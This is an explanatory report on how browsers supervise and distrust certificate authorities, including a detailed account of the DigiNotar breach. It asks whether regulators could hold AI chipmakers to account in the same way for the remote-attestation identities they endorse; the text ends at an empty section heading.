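# Certificate authority distrust on the web as a precedent for holding chipmakers to account for the identities they endorse

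## What do certificate authorities and chipmakers vouch for?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs digital certificates, which tie a website's name to a cryptographic key. Web browsers depend on these signatures to tell a bank's real server from an impostor's. The makers of browsers and operating systems choose which authorities to trust, and they have withdrawn that trust several times, including from DigiNotar in 2011, Symantec in 2017–2018, TrustCor in 2022 and eMudhra in 2026. A commercial authority has little to sell once browsers reject its certificates.

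AI chipmakers sign certificates too. A modern data-centre processor can hold a secret key and use it to sign a report on its identity and the software it runs, in a process called remote attestation. Someone far away can rely on the report only because the chipmaker has vouched for the key. A government that wanted to check remotely whether a data centre's chips were genuine and ran approved firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) would therefore depend on the chipmaker much as a browser depends on a CA. Browsers can punish a careless CA by refusing its signatures, and the question is whether a regulator could do the same to a chipmaker.

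### Keys, signatures and certificates

Both systems rely on public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of mathematically linked keys. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the signed message has changed, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone.

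A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a particular message, but not who that holder is. An attacker between a customer and a bank can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and present the public key as the bank's. Certificates address this by adding the signature of a certificate authority (CA), a third party whose public key the customer's browser already has. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the common rulebook of CAs and browser makers, define a certificate as a document that "uses a digital signature to bind a public key and an identity". It contains the name, the key, the CA's signature and the dates between which it is valid.

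### One connection to a website

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reproduces a certificate that serves as an example. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The certificate covers that address and names such as cloudflare-dns.com. DigiCert, an American CA, issued it, and it was valid from 2 January 2025 to 21 January 2026.

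Before signing a certificate, a CA has to check that the requester controls the name in it, for instance by asking them to publish a random value on the site. When a browser later connects to cloudflare-dns.com, the server sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser confirms that the name is the one the user asked for and that the certificate has not expired. It then checks DigiCert's signature, which was made with the key of an intermediate certificate that DigiCert uses for day-to-day work. Finally, it checks the intermediate against the root certificate above it. CAs generally keep root keys offline, so that a break-in to their everyday signing systems exposes an intermediate key but not the root key.

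The chain stops at the root because a root certificate is self-signed, and anyone can make one. DigiCert's root is trusted only because it is in the root store, the list of root certificates that a browser or operating-system maker accepts. If the chain leads to no root on the list, the user may see a warning or an error page, according to Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

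A CA promises only that the requester controlled the domain name when the CA signed the certificate. It does not vouch for the honesty of the site's owner, and a fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a lookalike address. Domains also change hands and private keys leak, so, as the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues, a certificate's contents become less reliable as time passes after signing.

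A CA can revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires, and in some circumstances the rules require it to do so within 24 hours. Getting that information to the browser is difficult. Asking the CA for a certificate's status slows the page down, sometimes gets no answer, and can reveal which sites a person visits. Housley and O'Donoghue (2016) reported in *Problems with the Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) for the World Wide Web* that mobile browsers did not check. Expiry is more dependable because the browser only has to read a date. The Forum has therefore voted to shorten the maximum life of a site certificate in steps. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200 days. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

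### Any authority can vouch for any site

Cloudflare chose DigiCert, but the browser cannot check that. It accepts a certificate for any site from any CA in its root store, so choosing a careful CA does not protect a site owner from careless ones. Housley and O'Donoghue point out that the browser cannot distinguish a certificate that the owner ordered from one that the owner has never heard of. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, concludes that the whole system is only as trustworthy as its worst-performing CA.

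Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address while testing. To exploit the error, an attacker would have needed one of the private keys, the ability to intercept traffic, and victims whose software accepted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said it had kept the private keys under its own control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

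Cloudflare notified Microsoft and Fina on 3 September 2025. About nine hours later, Microsoft, which had relied on Fina's signatures, reported that it was blocking the certificates. It did not need Fina's cooperation to do this. Fina, which had signed the certificates, took roughly another nine hours to revoke the last three.

Domain owners can partly limit who issues certificates for their domain by publishing a CAA record that names the permitted CAs. In 2016 Housley and O'Donoghue knew of only one major CA that checked these records; the Forum made the check mandatory from September 2017. But because the CA performs the check, the record doesn't protect against a CA that is negligent or controlled by intruders. A CA can also restrict an intermediate certificate to a limited set of domains. This suits a company or a university better than a global CA, which wants to sell certificates under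 every ending from .com to .hr.

### One check of an AI chip

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work among several roles:

- The **attester** is the device under examination, here the AI chip.
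- The **endorser**, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure itself and to sign the results.
- The **verifier** appraises the device's report.
- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's finding. Here that is the regulator.

One organisation can fill more than one role. A regulator could run its own verifier or use one that the chipmaker hosts, such as the cloud service that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes. In the second case, the company that endorses the chip also checks whether it passes verification.

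Each chip receives its own key pair in the factory, which makes later checks possible. The manufacturer can generate the keys outside the chip and copy them in, but must then keep the private key secret at every step. If the chip generates the keys itself, the private key never has to leave it. The manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip, or an attacker could substitute their own key and have it endorsed. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the chip's public key. The chain of certificates above it can resemble the web's. For one of its network switches, for example, NVIDIA has a self-signed root, an intermediate below it, and further intermediates at the manufacturing sites that certify individual devices.

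Once the chip is in a data centre, it measures its firmware each time it starts. In the layered design that Birkholz and colleagues describe, code in read-only memory takes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.) That software then measures the next piece, and so on.

Suppose now that the regulator asks for a check:

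1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
3. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key up to a key of the manufacturer's. It holds that key in a list of its own, the trust anchor store, which is the counterpart of a browser's root store.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report and looks for its nonce. This stops an operator from replaying an old report, made when the chip still ran approved firmware.
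5. It compares the measurements with the reference values, which are the measurements that genuine, approved firmware should produce. These too typically come from the manufacturer.
6. It passes its finding to the regulator.

A developer's forum post about NVIDIA's widely used Hopper processors, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes much the same sequence.

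A chipmaker therefore vouches for much more than a CA does. The regulator has to believe that the private key exists only inside a genuine chip, that this chip measures its firmware correctly, and that the reference values belong to the firmware the manufacturer says they do. A domain owner can recognise a false certificate for their own site, but most of what a chipmaker vouches for happened in its own factory and design offices, where outsiders seldom look. Anyone who compromises the process that puts keys into chips can forge reports that the verifier will accept.

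Even a sound endorsement does not show who owns a chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that admits only its own laptops to its network. The manufacturer's certificate can show that a laptop is genuine, but not that the company owns it. Likewise, a successful check would show a regulator that a genuine chip had responded, but the regulator would need a register matching keys to owners to learn whose chip it was.

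### The two systems side by side

Endorsements of hardware tend to last much longer than those of websites. A web server can fetch a new certificate automatically every few weeks, whereas a chip's identity dates from its manufacture. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the device certificate on the BlueField-3, a network processor, is stored in write-protected memory. OPC Foundation's *5.1 Device Identity*, a standard for industrial equipment, allows device certificates that never expire, but warns that the CA certificate above them may expire, after which nobody can fully verify the device. These long lifetimes make revocation more important, and the manufacturer controls it. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an NVIDIA-run service that reports whether its device identity certificates are still valid.

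| | Website | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches? | Any CA in the root store | The chip's manufacturer |
| For what? | The requester controlled the site's name at the time of signing | The key belongs to a genuine chip that measures and signs correctly; usually also what approved firmware looks like |
| Who relies on it? | The browser, on the user's behalf | The regulator, through a verifier |
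| Who can revoke? | The issuing CA; the site's owner can request it, and others can report problems | The manufacturer |
| How long does it last? | At most 200 days now, 47 from March 2029 | Potentially the working life of the hardware |

On the web, any certificate authority can vouch for any site, a weakness with no close equivalent among chipmakers. A chipmaker has no legitimate reason to endorse another's products, and a verifier can accept each maker's key only for that maker's own chips, so a failure at one company need not undermine checks on the others' chips. The drawback is that a chip's owner cannot turn to another company for an endorsement. NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates for the separate security chips in some of its systems. BlueField-3 can hold a customer's own certificates alongside NVIDIA's, but these do little to reassure a regulator when the customer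 is the party being inspected.

Refusing an endorser is technically easy in both systems. A browser maker deletes a root certificate from its store, or sets a date after which it accepts no new certificates from that root, and sends out an update. A regulator with its own verifier could remove a chipmaker's key from the trust anchor store just as quickly, and every chip from that maker would fail its next check. A website owner then gets a certificate from another CA and keeps the same server, whereas a data centre owner would have to replace the chips or persuade the regulator to accept some other proof of what they are.

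## How do browsers set and enforce rules for certificate authorities?

A browser maker can delete a root certificate with one software update, but this breaks every website whose certificate depends on that root. Browser makers therefore supervise certificate authorities (CAs) mostly by setting conditions for entry, requiring yearly audits, making CAs report their mistakes in public, and using several penalties short of removal.

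### Four root programs and a common rulebook

A CA that sells to the general public needs the approval of Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft, because a CA missing from any of their lists of trusted CAs has trouble finding customers. Each of the four runs a root program, the rules and staff by which it admits, supervises and removes CAs. Firefox uses Mozilla's list, and so do many Linux systems, because Mozilla lets other software makers copy and alter it. Apple and Microsoft build their lists into their operating systems. Google launched its own list for Chrome only in 2022.

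The root programs share most of their rules, called the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers negotiate in the CA/Browser Forum. The requirements apply to every CA in the chain, but only to certificates for servers reachable over the internet, so a company that issues certificates for its own internal systems can ignore them. A change needs the support of two thirds of the CAs voting and more than half of the browser makers. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but each root program requires CAs to obey the rules to stay on its list.

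Any browser maker can also require more than the Forum has agreed, which weakens the CAs' veto. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cap certificate lifetimes at about thirteen months. A few months later, Apple announced that its products would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and the CAs complied. Google says in *Moving Forward, Together* (2026), its list of changes under consideration, that it may put some new rules only in its own policy. One of Google's own rules limits each CA to two roots in Chrome from September 2027. DigiCert (2026) has reorganized its public business to comply, and has scheduled all its brands to switch to its two remaining roots in November 2026.

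The root programs also share records through the Common CA Database (CCADB). According to CCADB (2026), a CA must enter each new intermediate certificate within seven days of signing it and before the intermediate issues anything. Without this register, a browser maker would not know how many organisations could sign under a root it had approved. The database also holds each CA's contacts, policy documents and audit statements, and it alerts the root programs when there is a gap between two audit periods.

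### Admission and the value test

Mozilla charges nothing to add a root to its store, but getting a root into the major stores usually takes two to three years, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. An applicant to Mozilla has to generate its root key in front of an auditor, apply within five years of doing so, and show continuous audits from that day on. It must also be able to issue certificates automatically. Mozilla then decides through a public process. Apple decides twice a year, in time for its spring and autumn software releases (Apple, 2026). Microsoft was not accepting new CAs in March 2026, according to its *New CA Application* page.

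Meeting every written rule does not guarantee a CA a place in a browser's root store. Under Google Chrome's current policy, version 1.8 of February 2026, roots must give users value "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". Google judges value mainly by whether the CA is actively issuing site certificates, whether these appear across the internet, and whether Chrome relies on them when it connects. The policy contains no formula for weighing value against risk. Mozilla applies a similar test. In *CA/Quantifying Value*, it rejects claims of "millions of users" without data and turns away opaque or government-run CAs that cannot show a measurable benefit.

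Under this test, even a modest risk can outweigh the small benefit that a CA with a few hundred customers brings to Chrome's users. By the same reasoning, a CA that serves a large part of the web could commit worse faults before the risk outweighed the benefit, although its faults would also expose more people.

### What the yearly audit tests and what it has missed

Every CA on the lists needs a full audit at least once a year, under one of two schemes. The first, WebTrust, is the accounting profession's scheme, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, licenses its auditors. The second uses standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Under both, auditors examine how the CA protects its keys and network, and whether it follows the Baseline Requirements when checking applicants and issuing certificates. In a public statement, the auditors must identify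 every root and intermediate certificate they covered, name the sites they did and did not inspect, and comment on the year's incidents.

Browsers seldom remove a CA from their trusted lists over a bad audit finding alone. CCADB considers audits a way to reveal problems, and an automatic penalty would give CAs a reason to hide them. But it forbids auditors from reporting a breach of the rules as a "recommendation".

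The CA chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient. Root programs try to offset this by requiring accreditation and a statement of how law or professional rules bind the audit team to independence. Mozilla can also reject an audit and make the CA pay for another, from a different firm if necessary. In 2016 it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, whose reports had missed serious faults at the Chinese CA WoSign. DigiNotar had also passed its audits before its 2011 break-in.

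Outsiders can learn little from even a competent audit about how the auditor reached the verdict. In April, Wilson (2026) opened a public discussion for Mozilla in *MRSP 3.1* about the gap between auditors' general opinions and the underlying controls. Two months later, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced a new requirement to address this gap. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, CAs must obtain a Detailed Controls Report, in which the auditor describes the CA's controls, the tests of them and the results. Mozilla can require a CA to provide its latest report within 30 days but will keep it confidential, so the public will still see only the auditor's short statement.

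### A public incident report, step by step

Between audits, the root programs rely on CAs to report their own breaches of the rules and on outsiders to notice breaches. Any breach counts as an incident, from a false certificate for a bank to a late document. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 incidents in a year. A common kind was late revocation, sometimes because a complaint had gone to an out-of-date address or because customers did not respond. Reports go on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can file one or question the CA.

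CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) set the timetable for reporting incidents. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required the root certificates in Chrome to serve websites only. In one case, the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional reported in *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) that intermediate certificates for other purposes, such as timestamps and smart-card logins, also chained to its root. Google had pointed this out on 10 July, and announced that Chrome would accept no new certificates from the root after 30 September.

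1. The CA stops the fault if it can. In cases of misissuance it should almost always stop issuing from the affected systems at once, according to Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*.
2. Within 72 hours of learning of the problem, it posts a preliminary report on what went wrong, how many certificates are affected and whether the fault continues. Firmaprofesional took just under 68 hours. It listed seven intermediates, one more than Google had found.
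3. Anyone may ask questions. The CA has seven days to reply, if only to say when a full answer will come.
4. Within 14 days of the first disclosure, the CA posts a full report with a timeline and a root cause. Firmaprofesional's timeline was unflattering: it had twice confirmed that it would comply, and had left three messages from Google unanswered. As the root cause it named its failure to turn a general plan for moving to new roots into one with a deadline.
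5. The report lists remedies, each with a due date and a way to measure success. Firmaprofesional promised to issue all its website certificates through DigiCert by 31 August, which it did, and to ask browser makers to remove its own root.
6. Once the CA has finished the work and nobody has further questions, it posts a closing summary. A moderator calls for last comments and closes the report.

Firmaprofesional had more trouble reaching the last step. A commenter objected that leaving Chrome's list was no remedy while the seven intermediates remained valid, since the Baseline Requirements give a CA seven days to revoke an intermediate that breaks its own stated policies. The commenter also asked Google whether a CA may let a violation continue until the cut-off date. Firmaprofesional replied that it was reviewing whether the seven-day rule applied. Members of the public can thus question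 a CA openly, but only a browser maker can penalize it for a poor answer.

Missing a deadline is itself an incident and requires a further report. IdenTrust filed one titled *Full Incident Report for bug 2016585 was not published within 14 days*, and NETLOCK (2026), a Hungarian CA, filed another after missing the 72-hour limit. CAs report serious security flaws confidentially at first, because early publicity could help attackers. Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* requires them to notify Mozilla within 24 hours and to publish a report once the danger has passed.

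Revocation deadlines cause the most friction, because they disrupt customers who did nothing wrong. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had skipped part of a required check on about 83,000 certificates, which it then had 24 hours to revoke. One customer obtained a court order against revocation, and DigiCert gave some others several extra days. Google's staff replied on Bugzilla that they had no authority to grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. Mozilla's policy now also rules out exceptions, and under it CAs that repeatedly miss deadlines without good reason risk removal.

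### Penalties from mild to severe

A browser maker's mildest response is to demand that the certificate authority fix its problems. Mozilla can ask for a plan with dated milestones, or for an extra audit before the yearly one.

The next step is to restrict which of the CA's certificates the browser accepts. The browser can refuse certificates valid for longer than a set period, as Google proposed for Symantec in 2017, so that any faulty ones expire sooner. It can also accept certificates under a root only for certain domains. In 2014, an intermediate CA under the Indian government's root issued false certificates for Google's domains, and Google responded by limiting that root to a short list of Indian domains in Chrome.

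If only one intermediate is at fault, a browser maker can block it and leave the root alone. Mozilla does this through OneCRL and Google through CRLSets, lists that their browsers download in the background. Microsoft keeps a similar "disallowed" list for Windows. Requests to add a certificate to OneCRL go through Bugzilla, according to Mozilla's *CA/Bug Triage*. Blocking an intermediate is a mild penalty only if it is little used. Google warns that replacing a busy intermediate could mean revoking tens or hundreds of millions of certificates.

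A cut-off date is far more serious for the CA. The browser keeps accepting certificates issued before the date until they expire, but rejects all later ones. Chrome uses the timestamps that public logs attach to each certificate, because a dishonest CA could backdate the certificate itself. Microsoft (2025) set Entrust's cut-off at 16 April 2025. The CA loses its future browser business, while its customers have until their next renewal to switch to another CA. When Firmaprofesional reported that it had stopped issuing website certificates from its root, 948 were still valid, and Chrome's cut-off lets them remain so until they expire.

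Fully removing a root makes every certificate under it fail at once. This makes sense when the existing certificates are themselves suspect, for instance after a break-in, or when few of them remain. Mozilla and Google also retire roots routinely, not as a punishment, when their keys are more than 15 years old, and in 2026 Mozilla ended website trust for fourteen roots, three of them DigiCert's. These retirements give CAs and their customers regular practice in moving from one root to another.

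There is no fixed penalty for each fault, and a CA can even be removed over several minor concerns. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* lists warning signs that mean little on their own, such as a business address that is only a post office box. If several apply to a CA that Mozilla already trusts, Mozilla weighs the CA's risk against its value and may remove it or set a cut-off date.

### Why shorter lifetimes make penalties cheaper

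If a browser rejects only the certificates a CA issues after a cut-off date, site owners avoid sudden disruption, but the CA's older certificates keep working until they expire. When certificates could last up to 398 days, a browser maker had to accept the older ones for as long as thirteen months or break the websites using them. Once the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days, the wait will be less than seven weeks.

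The old certificates also go out of use faster in the meantime. If a CA's certificates all run for the maximum permitted lifetime of L days and its customers' renewal dates are spread evenly, the share still in use t days after the cut-off is 1 − t/L.

| Lifetime limit | In force | Share still in use 30 days after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | until March 2026 | 92% |
| 200 days | from March 2026 | 85% |
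| 100 days | from March 2027 | 70% |
| 47 days | from March 2029 | 36% |

A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes also makes removing a root less drastic. A browser maker could set a cut-off date for new certificates, wait seven weeks and delete the root without breaking any site that had changed CA at its normal renewal.

Short certificate lifetimes also push site owners towards automatic renewal, since hardly anyone wants to replace certificates by hand every few weeks. Google Chrome's policy requires all CAs on its list to support automation by March 2027. An owner whose server fetches its own certificates can often switch to another CA by changing a setting. A newer standard, ARI, lets a CA tell its customers' software to renew early, which makes mass revocation less disruptive. The difficulty of switching has always given badly run CAs some protection, because browser makers hesitate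 to impose it on site owners. As switching gets easier, browser makers' threats to distrust a CA become more believable. A cut-off date for a chipmaker would take effect far more slowly, because the regulator would keep accepting chips already sold for as long as they ran.

### Private power and public argument

Critics object that four private organisations decide which CAs can do business on the web, and that these organisations have interests of their own. Google runs a CA that competes with those it supervises. Few formal rules limit the organisations' power. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* leaves the choice of roots to Google's "sole discretion". Mozilla's policy allows it to remove a root at any time and for any reason, and does not require it to explain why it admitted or refused a CA.

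The defence is that most of the argument is public. Mozilla consults the public before it changes its policy, announces when it removes a CA for breaking the rules, and lets CAs appeal to a committee of senior Firefox developers. Anyone can read the incident reports and the questions that follow them. Participants also try to protect this openness. In a complaint on Bugzilla, one of them accused DigiCert of threatening legal action to stifle comments there, and argued that such threats undermine a "self-regulatory system" that had worked well for the industry.

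Openness makes it harder for a browser maker to act on a pretext, since CAs and their rivals can examine the evidence. But a CA still has no independent judge to appeal to. An appeal against a decision by Mozilla's staff goes to other people at Mozilla, and the other three companies deliberate in private, which makes their decisions even harder to contest.

### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union has challenged this arrangement by law. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification and trust services, created "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site and are issued by CAs that national authorities supervise. Browser makers gave these certificates no special standing. The revised regulation, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise them and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way (Article 45).

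Mozilla and several hundred security researchers protested while the text was being negotiated in 2023. They feared that browsers would have to accept any CA that a member state had approved, and could not hold it to stricter security rules than the EU's own. A government with influence over such a CA could then obtain false certificates and intercept traffic across the EU. Supporters of the article wanted users to be able to see who was behind a website, and wanted public authorities, rather than a few mostly American companies, to decide which CAs to trust.

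Article 45 of the final text still bars mandatory requirements for qualified certificates beyond those in the regulation. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front, leaves browser makers free to secure connections, authenticate domains and encrypt traffic with the technology they think best. On that reading, a browser can keep its own root program for the encrypted connection and use the qualified certificate only to display the owner's name. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding on their own, so how far browser makers can rely on this freedom is open to argument.

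Article 45a adds an emergency power that lets a browser maker take precautionary measures first and explain them afterwards if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of particular certificates. It must notify the European Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's holder in writing. The supervisor then investigates, and if it lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures. This power is much narrower than Mozilla's right to remove any root for any reason. It suits a case with identifiable bad certificates better than one based on a CA's ownership or a long record of poor answers.

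## What did the DigiNotar break-in teach browsers and governments?

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA founded in 1998 as a venture of notaries. By 2011 it belonged to an American company, VASCO. It sold website certificates under its own brand and also issued certificates that many Dutch public services relied on. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to make false certificates for Google and dozens of other names. DigiNotar found out in July and kept quiet. The company was bankrupt three weeks after the fraud became public.

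Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, investigated the break-in. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave the firm's interim findings after a week's work, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the final ones a year later.

### Six weeks of silence

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its signing servers on 1 July, and made the first false certificate on 10 July. A routine automated test that compared issued certificates with the company's records should have revealed the false certificate, but the test was not working. Staff got it working again on 19 July, and it showed a mismatch.

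DigiNotar revoked 128 false certificates that day, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. A security firm it called in reported on 27 July that the intruder had gained administrator rights on two of the signing servers. The next day DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had been checking whether a false certificate was still valid. It told neither the browser makers nor the government, and by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the problem.

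The three batches total 332 certificates. Fox-IT counted 531 and warned that even this list might be incomplete. One certificate that DigiNotar had missed was valid for any address ending in google.com. DigiNotar could not have found it by searching its records, because they did not include its serial number.

In August an attacker used this certificate to intercept Google users' traffic. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate site names into numerical addresses. Someone who typed in Google's site name would then have reached a different machine, which the certificate made look genuine. They counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The interim report had put the share above 99%. The number of people affected is less certain, since several can share one address and some older browsers left no trace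 in the logs.

Those logs were DigiNotar's own. Browsers that encountered the false certificate queried DigiNotar's status server to check whether it was still valid. Such servers normally returned "good" for any certificate the CA had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. Requests about the Google certificate rose quickly from 4 August, so for more than three weeks the server was in effect confirming to victims' browsers that a forged certificate was valid. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set the server to reject every serial number missing from the company's records.

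On 27 or 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran exposed the fraud when they went to a Google support forum and posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, called pinning, and rejected the certificate even though DigiNotar was on its list of trusted CAs. Firefox had no such check. Germany's computer emergency team passed the report to its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, around midday on 29 August. Govcert contacted DigiNotar, which revoked the certificate that evening. An attacker who hadn't targeted Google might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Certificate Transparency later addressed this weakness by putting certificates in public logs.

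### What the audits had certified

DigiNotar protected its signing servers much better against physical entry than against attack over the network, which is how the intruder got in. To reach the servers, staff had to pass through a double set of doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check. But Prins found unpatched software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines that Fox-IT examined. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was easy to guess by brute force.

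The accountancy firm PwC had audited DigiNotar against ETSI TS 101 456, a European standard for CAs that issue legally binding electronic signatures. The latest audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. A contributor to the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2011) compared Fox-IT's findings with the standard and argued that the yearly audit should have caught all five failings. The contributor still held DigiNotar primarily responsible.

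The bankruptcy trustee later cited the clean audits in DigiNotar's defence, arguing that since no auditor had objected to the single Windows domain, nothing showed that it fell short of accepted practice. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, rejected this argument in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), because an auditor's silence about a measure did not make it adequate. Dutch rules presumed that a company meeting the ETSI standard also met most of the legal requirements, but OPTA held that the facts Fox-IT reported had overturned that presumption.

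OPTA and the rest of the government had also relied on the auditors. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's internal audit service, found that the supervisors paid little attention to how thorough the audits were. Some auditors mainly checked that management had procedures, while others tested the technology. Auditors never came unannounced. OPTA usually asked for each year's report around August, and had not yet requested the March report when the scandal broke. The ministry in charge assumed that DigiNotar kept its government systems separate from its other systems, and trusted the auditor to have checked.

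Supervision also had a gap. OPTA oversaw certificates for legal signatures, and Logius, the state's digital services agency, oversaw those for government use, but no Dutch authority oversaw DigiNotar's ordinary website certificates. The same password gave access to DigiNotar's servers for all three kinds, so a weakness in the unsupervised part of the company put the supervised parts at risk.

### Why browsers chose complete removal

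Google told Mozilla about the false certificate on 29 August. *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate* (Nightingale, 2011) announced the same day that new versions of Firefox would stop trusting DigiNotar's root, because nobody could say how many false certificates existed. The Register (2011) reported a few days later that Google had added all DigiNotar certificates to a permanent block list in Chrome.

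Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons on 2 September for removing DigiNotar. First, DigiNotar had revoked false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for addons.mozilla.org, where Firefox users download extensions. Second, the scope of the breach was still unknown. Third, attackers were already using the certificates. DigiNotar had by then confirmed "more than 200" false certificates, though by Fox-IT's account it had revoked 332 in July.

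Not knowing which false certificates existed was enough reason for browsers to block DigiNotar's root at once. A browser can block false certificates one by one only if somebody has a list of them, and DigiNotar's records were no longer reliable. The signing servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter them, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues add that the intruder might have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems.

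A cut-off date would have helped little, because there were no public logs to show when DigiNotar had really signed a certificate. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory on 6 September that even deleting the root was not enough. If another CA had also signed DigiNotar's key (cross-signing), a browser could still find a valid chain through that CA. Mozilla therefore put the root and several intermediates on an explicit list of certificates to reject.

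DigiNotar's silence better explains why the removal was permanent. Mozilla compared DigiNotar with Comodo, a much larger CA that had issued false certificates after a break-in in March 2011. Fox-IT found the same signature in the intruder's scripts at both companies. Comodo had detected the fraud, contained it and told Mozilla immediately, and Mozilla kept it in Firefox. Mozilla doubted that DigiNotar would report the next breach in time for Mozilla to protect its users.

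Some readers of Mozilla's announcements suspected that Comodo had survived because of its size. The two cases are not enough to tell, since Comodo was both larger and more candid than DigiNotar. Another reader worried that removing DigiNotar would teach CAs to hide their mistakes better. The comparison with Comodo suggests that CAs do better to own up, but only if hiding a breach is risky. Suppose that owning up costs a CA an amount c in lost business, while exposure after a cover-up costs it the whole business, worth V. If p is the chance of exposure, the CA expects to lose less by staying silent whenever p × V is less than c. A browser maker can threaten removal so that a CA loses V if its cover-up is exposed, but in 2011 it had no systematic way of raising p.

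Another objection was that removing DigiNotar's root would harm its honest customers. One commenter proposed that another competent organisation take temporary control of DigiNotar instead. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla engineer, replied that new management could not recall the false certificates already in circulation, and that leaving the root in place endangered far more people than removing it would harm. The Dutch state took control of DigiNotar that same weekend, and its officials could not recall the certificates either.

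### A government that needed its supplier

DigiNotar was one of several companies that issued certificates under a state-owned root in the Dutch government's own certificate scheme, PKIoverheid. Its certificates secured the login service that citizens used for government websites, and the vehicle and land registers. Lawyers, notaries and bailiffs also used DigiNotar's certificates, many of them to sign legal documents.

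DigiNotar's contract required it to report serious incidents in this scheme to Logius. DigiNotar never told the state about the break-in, according to Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from the cabinet to parliament. The government's first warning was the message from Germany.

Even then, ministries relied on DigiNotar's account. In a conference call on 30 August, DigiNotar assured Govcert that the intruder had affected only its own-brand certificates, according to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*. Further calls that week produced no new information. While officials waited for Fox-IT, they told users of the government certificates that, as far as anyone knew, these were safe.

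The government also asked Mozilla to spare them. Mozilla agreed, so its first update blocked DigiNotar's own root but still accepted the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's root. Veditz admitted he had doubts, but said Mozilla had no evidence of a problem and had the government's assurance. The exemption kept Dutch services running, but it put Firefox users everywhere at risk because DigiNotar could still issue certificates that Firefox would accept for any site.

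On the afternoon of Friday 2 September, Fox-IT told DigiNotar and Govcert that it could no longer rule out that the intruder had reached the government certificates too. Ministers met that evening, and during the night the interior minister announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar. Mozilla dropped its exemption and blocked DigiNotar's intermediates, but not the state's root.

The government took roughly half a day to act on Fox-IT's findings, but it withdrew its trust four days later than Mozilla. Neither had known how far the breach extended. Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's own root for that reason, whereas the government kept trusting its part of DigiNotar's business until somebody produced evidence against it.

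### Taking over the company

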